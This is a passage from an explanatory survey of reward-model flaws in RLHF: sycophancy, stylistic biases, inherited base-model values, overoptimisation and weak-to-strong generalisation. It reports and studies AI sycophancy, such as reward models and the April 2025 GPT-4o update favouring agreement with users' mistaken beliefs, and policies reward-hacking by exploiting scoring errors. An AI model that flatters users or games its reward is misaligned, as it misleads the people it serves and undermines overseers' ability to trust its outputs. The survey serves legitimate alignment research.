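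Best-of-n works in much the same way, except that only the ranking of answers matters. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues show that selecting the best of $n$ changes the rate of agreement by

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\; U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

When $n$ is large, raising $U$ to the power $n-1$ puts almost all the weight on the top-ranked answers. In the example with the absurd answers, the best of eight answers would agree with the user more than 99% of the time, even though the average gap favours correcting the user.

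This may help explain the mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Agreement could be common among the top-scoring comments on an argument, where almost any verdict can sound reasonable, and rare among the top-scoring answers to a factual question. Sharma and colleagues did not report the score distributions that would confirm this explanation.

### How often scores favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions from Sharma's study, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the AI's previous one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

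On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. A developer who looked only at the average over all prompts could easily miss the prompts on which training would push the policy towards repeating the user's mistake.

The researchers next sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n on ordinary answers from a different language model. As $n$ increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select answers, so some connection was to be expected. The result still shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions also applies to answers another model writes without them. It also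 shows that the reversals described above were not common enough to make the prediction fail.

The gaps may not be due only to agreement. The instruction to support the user could also have made answers warmer, more assertive or different in length, and the researchers did not control for this. Not every prompt contains a mistake, since one asks for the AI's favourite colour and suggests blue. The theory starts from raters' choices, but nobody asked people to compare the agreeing and correcting answers, so it is unknown whether the 30% to 40% figure reflects what raters would choose.

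Deferring to the user can be reasonable when one doesn't know the answer. To account for this, Fein and colleagues first had each of their five reward models score the options for questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, with no hint from the user. They kept only the questions on which the correct option scored highest, then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer and measured how often the reward model favoured that answer.

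| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

An ideal reward model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, but none of the models reached either figure. Skywork-Qwen-8B was the least affected by wrong suggestions, but it still favored nearly a quarter of them on questions it had just ranked correctly.

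AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted almost every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones, which looks like a pull towards the user. DeBERTa abandoned the right answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so its scores seem to have been unstable rather than deferential. A reward model that guessed at random among four options would pass the filter on a quarter of the questions, so some of DeBERTa's correct rankings were probably luck.

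The effect of a user's suggestion also depends on the subject. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted 76% of wrong suggestions on maths questions but only 27% on the factual questions in PlausibleQA. On maths questions it had originally got wrong, it accepted a correct suggestion 96% of the time. Its maths scores thus agreed with the user most of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. Suggestions had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B in PlausibleQA, where it accepted 12% of wrong suggestions and, on questions it had got wrong, only 27% of correct ones.

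A reward model may rank the right option first by only a small margin. In that case, a suggestion from a user who is usually well informed should perhaps change the ranking, but the filter counts this as a failure. The test would be more precise if it accounted for the size of the correct option's original lead. It would also help to know how people respond to the same suggestions. A rater who knew the answer would presumably reject a wrong suggestion, so on questions that raters can answer, the reward models may be more sycophantic than the raters they are supposed to predict.

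### Rating answers to one's own questions

A user who rates an answer to their own question holds whatever belief the question expresses, which a third-party rater may not share. InstructGPT's raters were mostly third parties, while Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own prompts. Anthropic's crowdworkers were in between, since they wrote their own messages but may not have cared about the subject or believed what they wrote.

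Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like an answer that seems supportive and spares the user embarrassment, even if they don't share the user's view, or they may favour the answer that matches their own belief. The second reason applies more strongly when the rater wrote the prompt, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having people rate answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic reward models and policies, though nobody has tested this directly.

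How a reward model scores agreement with the user can depend on whether the raters are users or third parties. Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat. Raters who share the belief choose the answer that agrees with the user 88% of the time, and raters who know better choose it 12% of the time. If all the raters are users who hold the belief and are rating answers to their own questions, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer 2 points higher than the one that corrects them. If the raters are third parties and a fifth of them share the belief, they choose the agreeing answer 27% of the time, and the model learns to score it 1 point lower. Third-party raters stop favoring the correction once half of them share the belief. That would fit the results of Sharma's experiment, in which the crowdworkers were independent of the user but became less reliable as the misconceptions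 became more believable.

The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues are compatible with the conjecture. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred agreement far more strongly than Anthropic's paid crowdworkers did, and many of those voters may have been asking about their own lives. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and language models. A proper test would have the person who asked and someone who didn't rate the same answers.

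Some evidence suggests that people rate agreement highly when they have a personal stake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with an AI. People rated answers as better and trusted the AI more when it took their side, although this left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Whether these were bad judgments depends on whether the raters wanted help handling the conflict or just support.

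In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their views too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports as consistent with their theory, since OpenAI attributed the problem to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

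The person who gives a thumbs-up also wrote the prompt, so the episode fits the conjecture about own-prompt rating as well, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is not a clean test. Thumbs-up data also differ from preference pairs because the user sees one answer instead of two, and only users who choose to click give a rating. The existing reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, which may be more informative. A reward learned from preferences can push towards agreement or against it, and in Shapira's experiment it pushed against agreement on most prompts.

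Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback from rules or AI judges, which might not favour agreement as human feedback does. They also derive a penalty on agreement, which a later section covers with other corrections. But AI judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

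## Biases in the score that raters do not share

A reward model that copied its raters perfectly would have all their preferences and no others. Earlier evidence suggested that real reward models fall short of this. OpenAssistant's model, for example, penalised hedging far more heavily than the choices in its training data did. But in most of those experiments, people never saw the pairs used to test the reward models, so the experiments couldn't measure how often people and reward models disagreed.

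### Pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares the preferences of people and reward models on the same pairs of answers. It tests the effects of length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, defined as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 prompts, rewrote each answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, so that any incidental changes from rewriting would affect both versions.

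Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were paid participants from the United States and Britain, who had to explain each choice. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because the prompts were about research on language processing and judging the responses took specialist knowledge.

Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the people chose that version, and 0 otherwise. Bharadwaj and colleagues define

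$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the reward model favours the feature, and it can also be calculated for people. Miscalibration is how often the reward model disagrees with the majority of those people.

The four reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was lowest on structure, at about 15% of pairs, and the models favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The models and people also favoured the more sycophantic answer at similar rates, but they disagreed on 40.6% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on over 50%. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

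A reward model can favor a feature as often as people do without agreeing with them about particular answers. Two judges who each picked the structured answer in a random 89.5% of pairs would disagree on about 19% of them. The reward models and people disagreed on 15%, which is only slightly better. The reward models had learned that people usually like structure, but there is little sign that they had learned when people don't. For jargon, judges choosing independently at the observed rates would disagree on 48% of pairs, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which jargon-filled answers people would accept.

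The jargon result shows that a reward model can also err by lacking a preference that people have. The reward models were close to neutral about jargon, while people rejected it four times out of five. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which looks for the features that drive a reward model's scores, identified polished or prestigious language as a possible bias in another model, but did not compare that model's preferences with people's.

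The result for length may be consistent with the evidence that raters prefer longer answers. GPT-4o was instructed to make these answers longer and change nothing else, so the extra words presumably added little information, and Hu and colleagues argue that people mostly like long answers for what they contain. The reward models seem to have been worse than the raters at distinguishing added length from added information.

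The human verdicts on single pairs are less reliable than the averages. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Their rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on about 57% of the vagueness pairs, 42% for structure, 32% for jargon, 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the judges could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Three other people might well have reversed many of the verdicts on length and sycophancy, so even an excellent model of raters would have disagreed with many of them. The vagueness verdicts were the most consistent, but they came from experts who were looking for this bias. Ordinary raters might have been more impressed by the broad answers.

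The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature between the two answers with the choice that people or a reward model made. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. They describe the reward model as relying on the features almost three times as strongly as people do. The opposite signs matter more, because a reward model that only exaggerated these people's tastes would also have a negative correlation.

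Such a mismatch can arise in several ways, and different experiments are needed to detect them.

| Source of error | Experiment that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Someone or something other than the raters labelled the training data | Have the raters judge the training pairs themselves |
| The base model already had the preference | Train different base models on the same pairs |
| The training data was too limited | Train the same base model on other samples, or on more pairs |
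| The test answers are unlike the training answers | Test familiar and unfamiliar kinds of answer with the same raters |

### Who labelled the training data

All four reward models were trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork collection, a widely used set of preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs to see whether the biases came from the data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. Most of the labels didn't come from people, although the paper calls them human preferences.

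Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they assembled the original collection of 81,973 pairs.

| What decided the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People's ratings of helpfulness | 7,221 | 9% |
| A rule about refusing or complying | 6,709 | 8% |

Version 0.2 is slightly smaller, at about 77,000 pairs, so its proportions may differ a little. For the largest group, Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues list the annotator of the last group as human because its source is a safety dataset with human labels, but they built the pairs by rule, choosing refusals for harmful requests and compliant answers for harmless ones. Even in the group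 with human ratings, the pairs came from separate helpfulness scores for each answer.

The developers' own judgment also shaped the data. ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above answers from the 70-billion-parameter versions. Liu and colleagues considered this a flaw in ArmoRM, so they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from the older 70-billion-parameter model's scores to make the order match their expectations. They then kept the highest-scoring 30% of pairs in mathematics and in coding, and 10% of the rest. Almost half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled are about mathematics.

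The disagreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that reward models copy their raters badly, since the models may have copied ArmoRM well. ArmoRM has strong biases, such as a preference for bold text, and a reward model trained on its scores can learn mistakes that no person made. The experiment does show that, whatever the reason, these scores are a poor guide to what people choose on jargon and vagueness, which matters to any developer who uses such a model in place of people.

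AI labels can also reduce a bias. The GPT-4 group in the Skywork collection contains well-presented answers with deliberate errors, designed to teach reward models not to rely on appearances. But AI judges have biases too. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and the models favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

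The share of human labels is harder to determine for newer reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, starts from 40 million pairs, which people and AI curated together. At that scale people can't have compared every pair with care, so calling such a model's score "human preference" leaves out a good deal of machine judgment.

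### What the base model brings

A reward model starts out as a language model, with associations it learned from ordinary text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found a way to see some of the associations that survive reward training. The researchers had ten leading reward models score every word-piece in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because this covers every possible answer of that length, it shows which one each model scores highest without relying on a sample.

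Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom". Across the ten models, the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their rankings differed.

The follow-up *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used psychologists' lists of "agency" words, which concern individual goals (such as freedom, success and ability), and "communion" words, which concern relationships (such as love, family and friendship). Over 27 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing ever, so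 the models were responding to what the words mean in context and not simply giving high scores to words that their base models use often.

The same difference exists in the language models before any reward training. To show this, Christian and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal RLHF policy. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for reward $r$, starting from $\pi_0$, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

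The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so any two language models define a reward that would turn the first into the second. If the first is Gemma and the second is Llama, this reward shows what one would have to encourage in Gemma to make it answer like Llama.

The raw ratio is misleading in practice, because it takes extreme values for nonsense answers that neither model would ever give. The researchers therefore weighted it by how likely the answer is:

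$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for the answer and $q$ is Llama's. They checked the measure by training a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 word-pieces and "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew as the models got larger.

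The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training and shrank over the first few thousand steps. The rankings settled about a third of the way through, but a gap remained.

Training on more data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. Christian and colleagues trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preference pairs from a second collection, and concluded that it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference. The source of the data mattered little. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma versions after 100,000 pairs, and another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. That team had used a training method designed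 to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues suggest that it may also have preserved the base model's preferences.

Two reward models that learned from the same labels but rank "love" and "freedom" in opposite orders can't both be predicting the majority of raters correctly. At least one is wrong for a reason that has nothing to do with the raters. No one asked the raters which word they preferred, and the most likely explanation is that few of the training pairs bear on the choice. The loss then barely constrains it, so the ranking depends mostly on the base model's associations.

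One-word answers are an unusual test, and how a reward model scores words about love may have little effect on its score for a paragraph about tax. But the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, using search methods that other researchers had developed to get past chatbots' safety training. The differences between the two families were medium-sized by the usual statistical convention. Christian and colleagues point out that they examined only a few kinds of value. If a reward model inherits many such leanings from its base model, overriding them all may take far more data.

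### Shortcuts in the data

A reward model trained on human labels may not learn why people chose as they did. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two datasets in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. In both datasets, people judged answers to their own prompts. The first, PRISM, has about 1,400 users from 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The second was the English part of Community Alignment, where a single language model wrote every answer.

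To find out what a reward model had memorised, they trained it 25 times on different selections of users. Each preference pair was in the training data 20 times and out of it five times. They then compared the average probability that the models gave to the person's actual choice:

$$\text{memorisation} = \bar{p}_{\,\text{in training}} - \bar{p}_{\,\text{held out}}$$

Suppose a user chose a one-word answer over a long one. If the reward models that trained on this pair give the choice a probability of 85%, and the others give it 35%, the pair's memorisation score is the difference, 0.5. The general pattern in the data favoured the long answer, so the models that trained on the pair got it right only by learning it as an exception. A pair that the models predict equally well whether or not they trained on it scores zero.

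The researchers tested which of 84 features of each answer, along with information about the users and the language models, predicted the reward models' performance. In PRISM, the strongest factor was which language model had written the answers. A reward model receives only text, so it must have recognised the language models by their style. It tended to favour models that users also favoured on average. On unseen pairs, it performed much worse when the user had chosen an answer from a generally less popular model.

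This shortcut is a reasonable way to predict what people will like, since better language models write better answers more often. But users chose an answer for what it said, while the reward model's score depends partly on which language model wrote it. The shortcut will fail when a weak model happens to write well, or when a policy learns to imitate a popular model's style without its accuracy. Tests won't reveal this if the training and evaluation answers come from the same language models, because the shortcut works on those pairs.

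In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in their English or the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models were memorising a quirk of how the dataset was collected. These users may also have preferred different answers. If so, the reward models' error was to predict that they would choose like everyone else. The data can't separate the two explanations, because education and recruitment wave coincide almost completely.

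Length and compliance caused more familiar errors. The reward models predicted that longer, more complex answers would win, and that answers that did what the user asked would beat refusals. They had to memorise the exceptions, and on unseen pairs they applied the general rule. The WebGPT reward model had done the same with length. By contrast, the reward models seem to have underestimated how much people like to have their assumptions accepted, because they did markedly worse on unseen pairs in which only the chosen answer uncritically accepted the user's framing.

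The wider the gap between a user's ratings of two answers, the better the reward models predicted which one the user preferred if they had trained on that pair, but their predictions for unseen pairs improved little. The models could therefore fit strong preferences in training without learning to recognise them in new text. This is surprising because one would expect them to learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise the close calls. For PRISM, the size of the gap was part of the training objective, which may explain some of this, but a similar pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where it wasn't.

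These experiments probably overstate how much a developer's reward model would memorise. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained small models, with 1 billion parameters, for three passes through the data to make memorisation easier to study, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. A smaller check with 3-billion-parameter models gave very similar results. The analysis finds associations between features and errors, so it can't prove that the reward models used a particular feature.

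### A preference for certain writing styles

Public reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers from a mixture of 24 language models and measured how natural each one would be for ten others. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it didn't write. Let $s_m$ be the logarithm of the probability that model $m$ gives to an answer, divided by the answer's size in bytes. Fluent, ordinary text scores highly with every model, so the researchers subtracted the typical value for the other nine:

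$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k$$

A high value means the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the other models. They then correlated this value with the scores from their five reward models.

The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 for DeBERTa to 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Three of the Skywork and AllenAI models gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 models, while DeBERTa gave it higher scores.

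The base model can't be the whole explanation. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores correlated at 0.17 with the style of Llama 3.1 8B, but at only 0.06 with that of Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn to favour styles common in preference data. This would fit the PRISM result, where the reward models recognised popular writers. But the researchers didn't hold the quality of the answers constant. Good answers may look more natural to Qwen2.5-7B than bad ones, in which case people might share the preference.

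### Questions and answers unlike the training data

Fein and colleagues also found that a reward model's judgment can depend on the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. They placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest public reward models, accuracy on general knowledge questions hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across positions. On maths questions the standard deviation was 7.6 points, and for DeBERTa it was 27.7.

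The effect also appeared when the question listed the options in a sentence, without the letters A to D. In this format, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but by about 3 points or less on the other three tests. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models usually favoured the first.

A person who can solve the problem has no reason to care where the answer appears in a list. People who are guessing may well favor certain positions, but Fein and colleagues didn't test whether they do. They note that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so the raters' choices would give the models almost no information about how to treat the order of options, much as they give little about love and freedom.

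Tests on ordinary answers can miss a bias that appears on unusual ones. The newer reward models, for example, penalised very wordy maths solutions. But when Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each of 807 other maths questions 64 times, the same reward models' scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and +0.03). The comparison is loose because the questions and the writer differed, but it suggests that the penalty mainly affects solutions that are much longer than usual.

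### Overoptimisation

Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, including unusual answers with mistakenly high scores, so these answers turn up more often than they would by chance. When this goes so far that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, researchers call it overoptimisation.

Selecting answers by a reward model's score can raise raters' approval even when the score contains errors. An answer's score can be written as $r = h + e$, where $h$ is the score a perfect model of the raters would give and $e$ is the reward model's own error. If $h$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed across the answers to a prompt, each with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 64 answers scores about 3.3 points above average. On average, half of this lead comes from $h$, because selection favours large errors as much as large merits.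 The score exaggerates the improvement, but raters still approve of the selected answers more than of typical ones, however many answers are drawn.

Rare, large errors can barely affect measured accuracy and still determine which answers get chosen. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains some odd feature that adds 10 undeserved points, enough to beat any ordinary answer. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs would include such an answer, so the error would hardly change the result of the usual accuracy test. Best-of-n would pick one of these answers 0.8% of the time with eight samples, 40% with 512, and 98% with 4,096. In reinforcement learning, a much smaller error can have the same effect. At $\beta = 0.05$, a single undeserved point would make the ideal policy write answers with the feature nearly all the time, even though the starting model almost never did.

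In their work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues optimised harder and harder against a reward model. The reward model predicted steady improvement, but real raters' approval of the summaries rose at first and then declined.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). It would have cost too much to ask people at every stage, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters. The gold model labelled preference pairs, smaller "proxy" reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers optimised answers against the proxies while tracking the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in gold score under best-of-n closely followed

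$$d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{g}}\, d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{g}}$ are constants fitted for each proxy. The gold score climbs until $d = \alpha/2\beta_{\text{g}}$ and then falls, and by $d = \alpha/\beta_{\text{g}}$ the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in it. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, allowed more improvement before the decline.

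In this experiment the gold model's judgment was correct by definition, so the decline came entirely from differences between the reward model and the source of its labels, not from a bias the two shared. Overoptimisation would therefore occur even with infallible raters, as long as the reward model copied them imperfectly. The experiment can't show how large the effect is with people, because the gold and proxy models were the same kind of network and may have shared weaknesses that a person would not have.

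Newer reward models are better, but reward models still differ widely when used to select answers. When Fein and colleagues had their five models pick the best of the 64 attempts at each maths question, DeBERTa's choice was correct 32.8% of the time and Skywork-Qwen-8B's 71.9%. Both chose from the same attempts, so on at least 39% of the questions a correct solution was available and DeBERTa gave a higher score to a wrong one. A rater who checked the working would have rejected DeBERTa's choice.

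Averaging several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. But Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models share some errors. This is expected if some errors come from shared training data and others from the base model, since retraining with a different random seed changes neither.

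New human labels can separate the reward model's own errors from those it shares with raters. If a policy has found answers that only the reward model scores highly, people who compare these answers with ordinary ones will choose the ordinary ones, and the next reward model will learn to score the others lower. If the policy has instead learned to exploit a weakness in the raters' own judgement, such as their trust in a confident tone, raters will favour its answers again.

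## Judging better than the raters

A reward model that disagrees with its raters can be more accurate than they are. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. The best-fitting score difference is then about 0.85 in favour of the better answer, so the reward model always ranks the pair correctly, while each rater is wrong 30% of the time.

The usual accuracy test would not show this achievement, because even a perfect ranking matches only 70% of the raters' labels on pairs like this one.

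### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Developers often collect only one label per pair, so the averaging has to happen across pairs. Suppose a thousand different pairs each contain a correct answer and one with an arithmetic error, and raters choose the correct answer 70% of the time. If the network learns to recognise the error as what the pairs have in common, it has in effect a thousand votes on whether such errors are bad, split about 700 to 300. If it treats each pair separately, it can only memorise the labels, 30% of which are wrong.

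Random error in the ratings still makes a reward model less accurate when data is limited. In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) corrupted the comparisons by increasing amounts and found that the fitted rewards did worse on clean test data. Close calls need many more labels. Detecting a 55% majority, for example, takes almost 20 times as many as detecting a 70% majority with the same confidence.

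Raters' error rates also vary across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Uneven error rates alone don't spoil the ranking, because a pair ends up in the correct order whether 55% or 95% of raters are right about it. The ranking fails when fewer than half are right, as happens when most raters share a mistake.

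Raters' average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a reward model can learn from them. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, a reward model trained on raters who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would always be right. One trained on raters who are all right on the same 80% of pairs and all wrong on the rest would be right 80% of the time. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes a related argument using a mathematical model of several imperfect supervisors. In that model, the best supervisor depends on which errors pass to the student, and a developer who weights supervisors by their own errors alone can do arbitrarily worse than the best weighting.

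In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the effects of training a student on a supervisor's mistakes and on random ones. Both the supervisor and the student were simple classifiers, trained on a language model's internal activity to answer science questions. The supervisor used only some of the available features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all the mistakes in the supervisor's labels. It reproduced most of them and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were no more accurate than the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

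They then combined the two by adding random flips to the supervisor's labels. The student's accuracy returned to about the supervisor's level, so it had filtered out the random flips but kept the systematic mistakes. By the same logic, a reward model trained on careless raters who like long answers should filter out their careless errors but still favor long answers.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

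The main experiments by Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of human raters. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

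Here each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that recovers a tenth of the gap scores 62%.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. But on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

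The "correct" labels in the ChatGPT data were people's choices, so even full recovery would not have meant judging better than people. The experiment shows that a reward model can predict those choices somewhat better than the small model whose labels it was trained on. Only the tasks with independent answers show a student getting closer to the truth than its supervisor, and the supervisor in those tasks was a small network whose mistakes may be unlike a person's.

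On the ChatGPT data, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. It seems to have learned what it had in common with the supervisor first and the supervisor's mistakes later. With unlimited data, the student would copy the supervisor perfectly and be no more accurate. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual theoretical explanations for why real students do better: they have more capacity than the supervisor, stronger or different constraints on their training, or too little training to learn all its errors.

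Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size. OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization* reports that the method didn't work on the ChatGPT preference data. Training the student to write the answers in that data, without using the labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the share recovered. When the researchers also used the true labels to stop training at the best moment, the student recovered 30% to 40%, but a developer with those labels would not need the weak supervisor.

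### What pretraining makes easy to learn

Burns and colleagues expected students to do well because the supervisor doesn't have to teach them the task. A model that can write complicated code should already represent, in some form, whether a piece of code does what the user asked. It also represents many other things, so the labels only have to indicate which one it should report.

The pretrained network may already represent both whether an answer is correct, which the direct translator reports, and whether a rater would think it correct, which the human simulator reports. Both fit most pairs equally well, so the network will tend to use the one that pretraining made more prominent. If that is correctness, training may end before the raters' mistakes teach the network to predict their judgments instead.

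A reward model is more likely to learn to judge correctness than to predict raters' errors on tasks that the base model does well and where raters make mistakes for many unrelated reasons, such as fatigue or a misread line. To predict those mistakes, the network would have to learn each cause separately, whereas it could apply one check for correctness to every pair of responses.

A reward model should be less likely to judge better than its raters when correctness is hard to compute and the appearance of correctness is easy to detect. A network may be unable to check a long proof but easily recognise that it is tidy and cites well-known theorems. Pretraining can also favour the rater's view, since ordinary text records what people believe, including popular misconceptions. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may be too optimistic on this point, because their student models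 had never trained on text by the small models that supervised them. Language models learn from huge amounts of text by people, so they are likely to become very good at predicting human judgments.

In experiments where one model supervised another, larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. Expecting the same with human raters would be risky, because a larger model may understand both the task and the raters better.

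### Later experiments with preference data

Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) repeated the experiment with reward models on six public preference datasets. Their teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and their students had 8 billion. With ordinary training, the Llama student beat its teacher on new pairs from all six datasets, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. The Qwen student beat its teacher on only three, and its results ranged from 3.1 points worse to 1.5 points better.

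In five of the 12 cases, the student also beat an identical model trained on the original labels, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. These margins are small and could be partly luck, but averaging may also help explain them. The teacher's probability for each pair drew on what it had learned from other pairs, while the original label might be one person's mistake.

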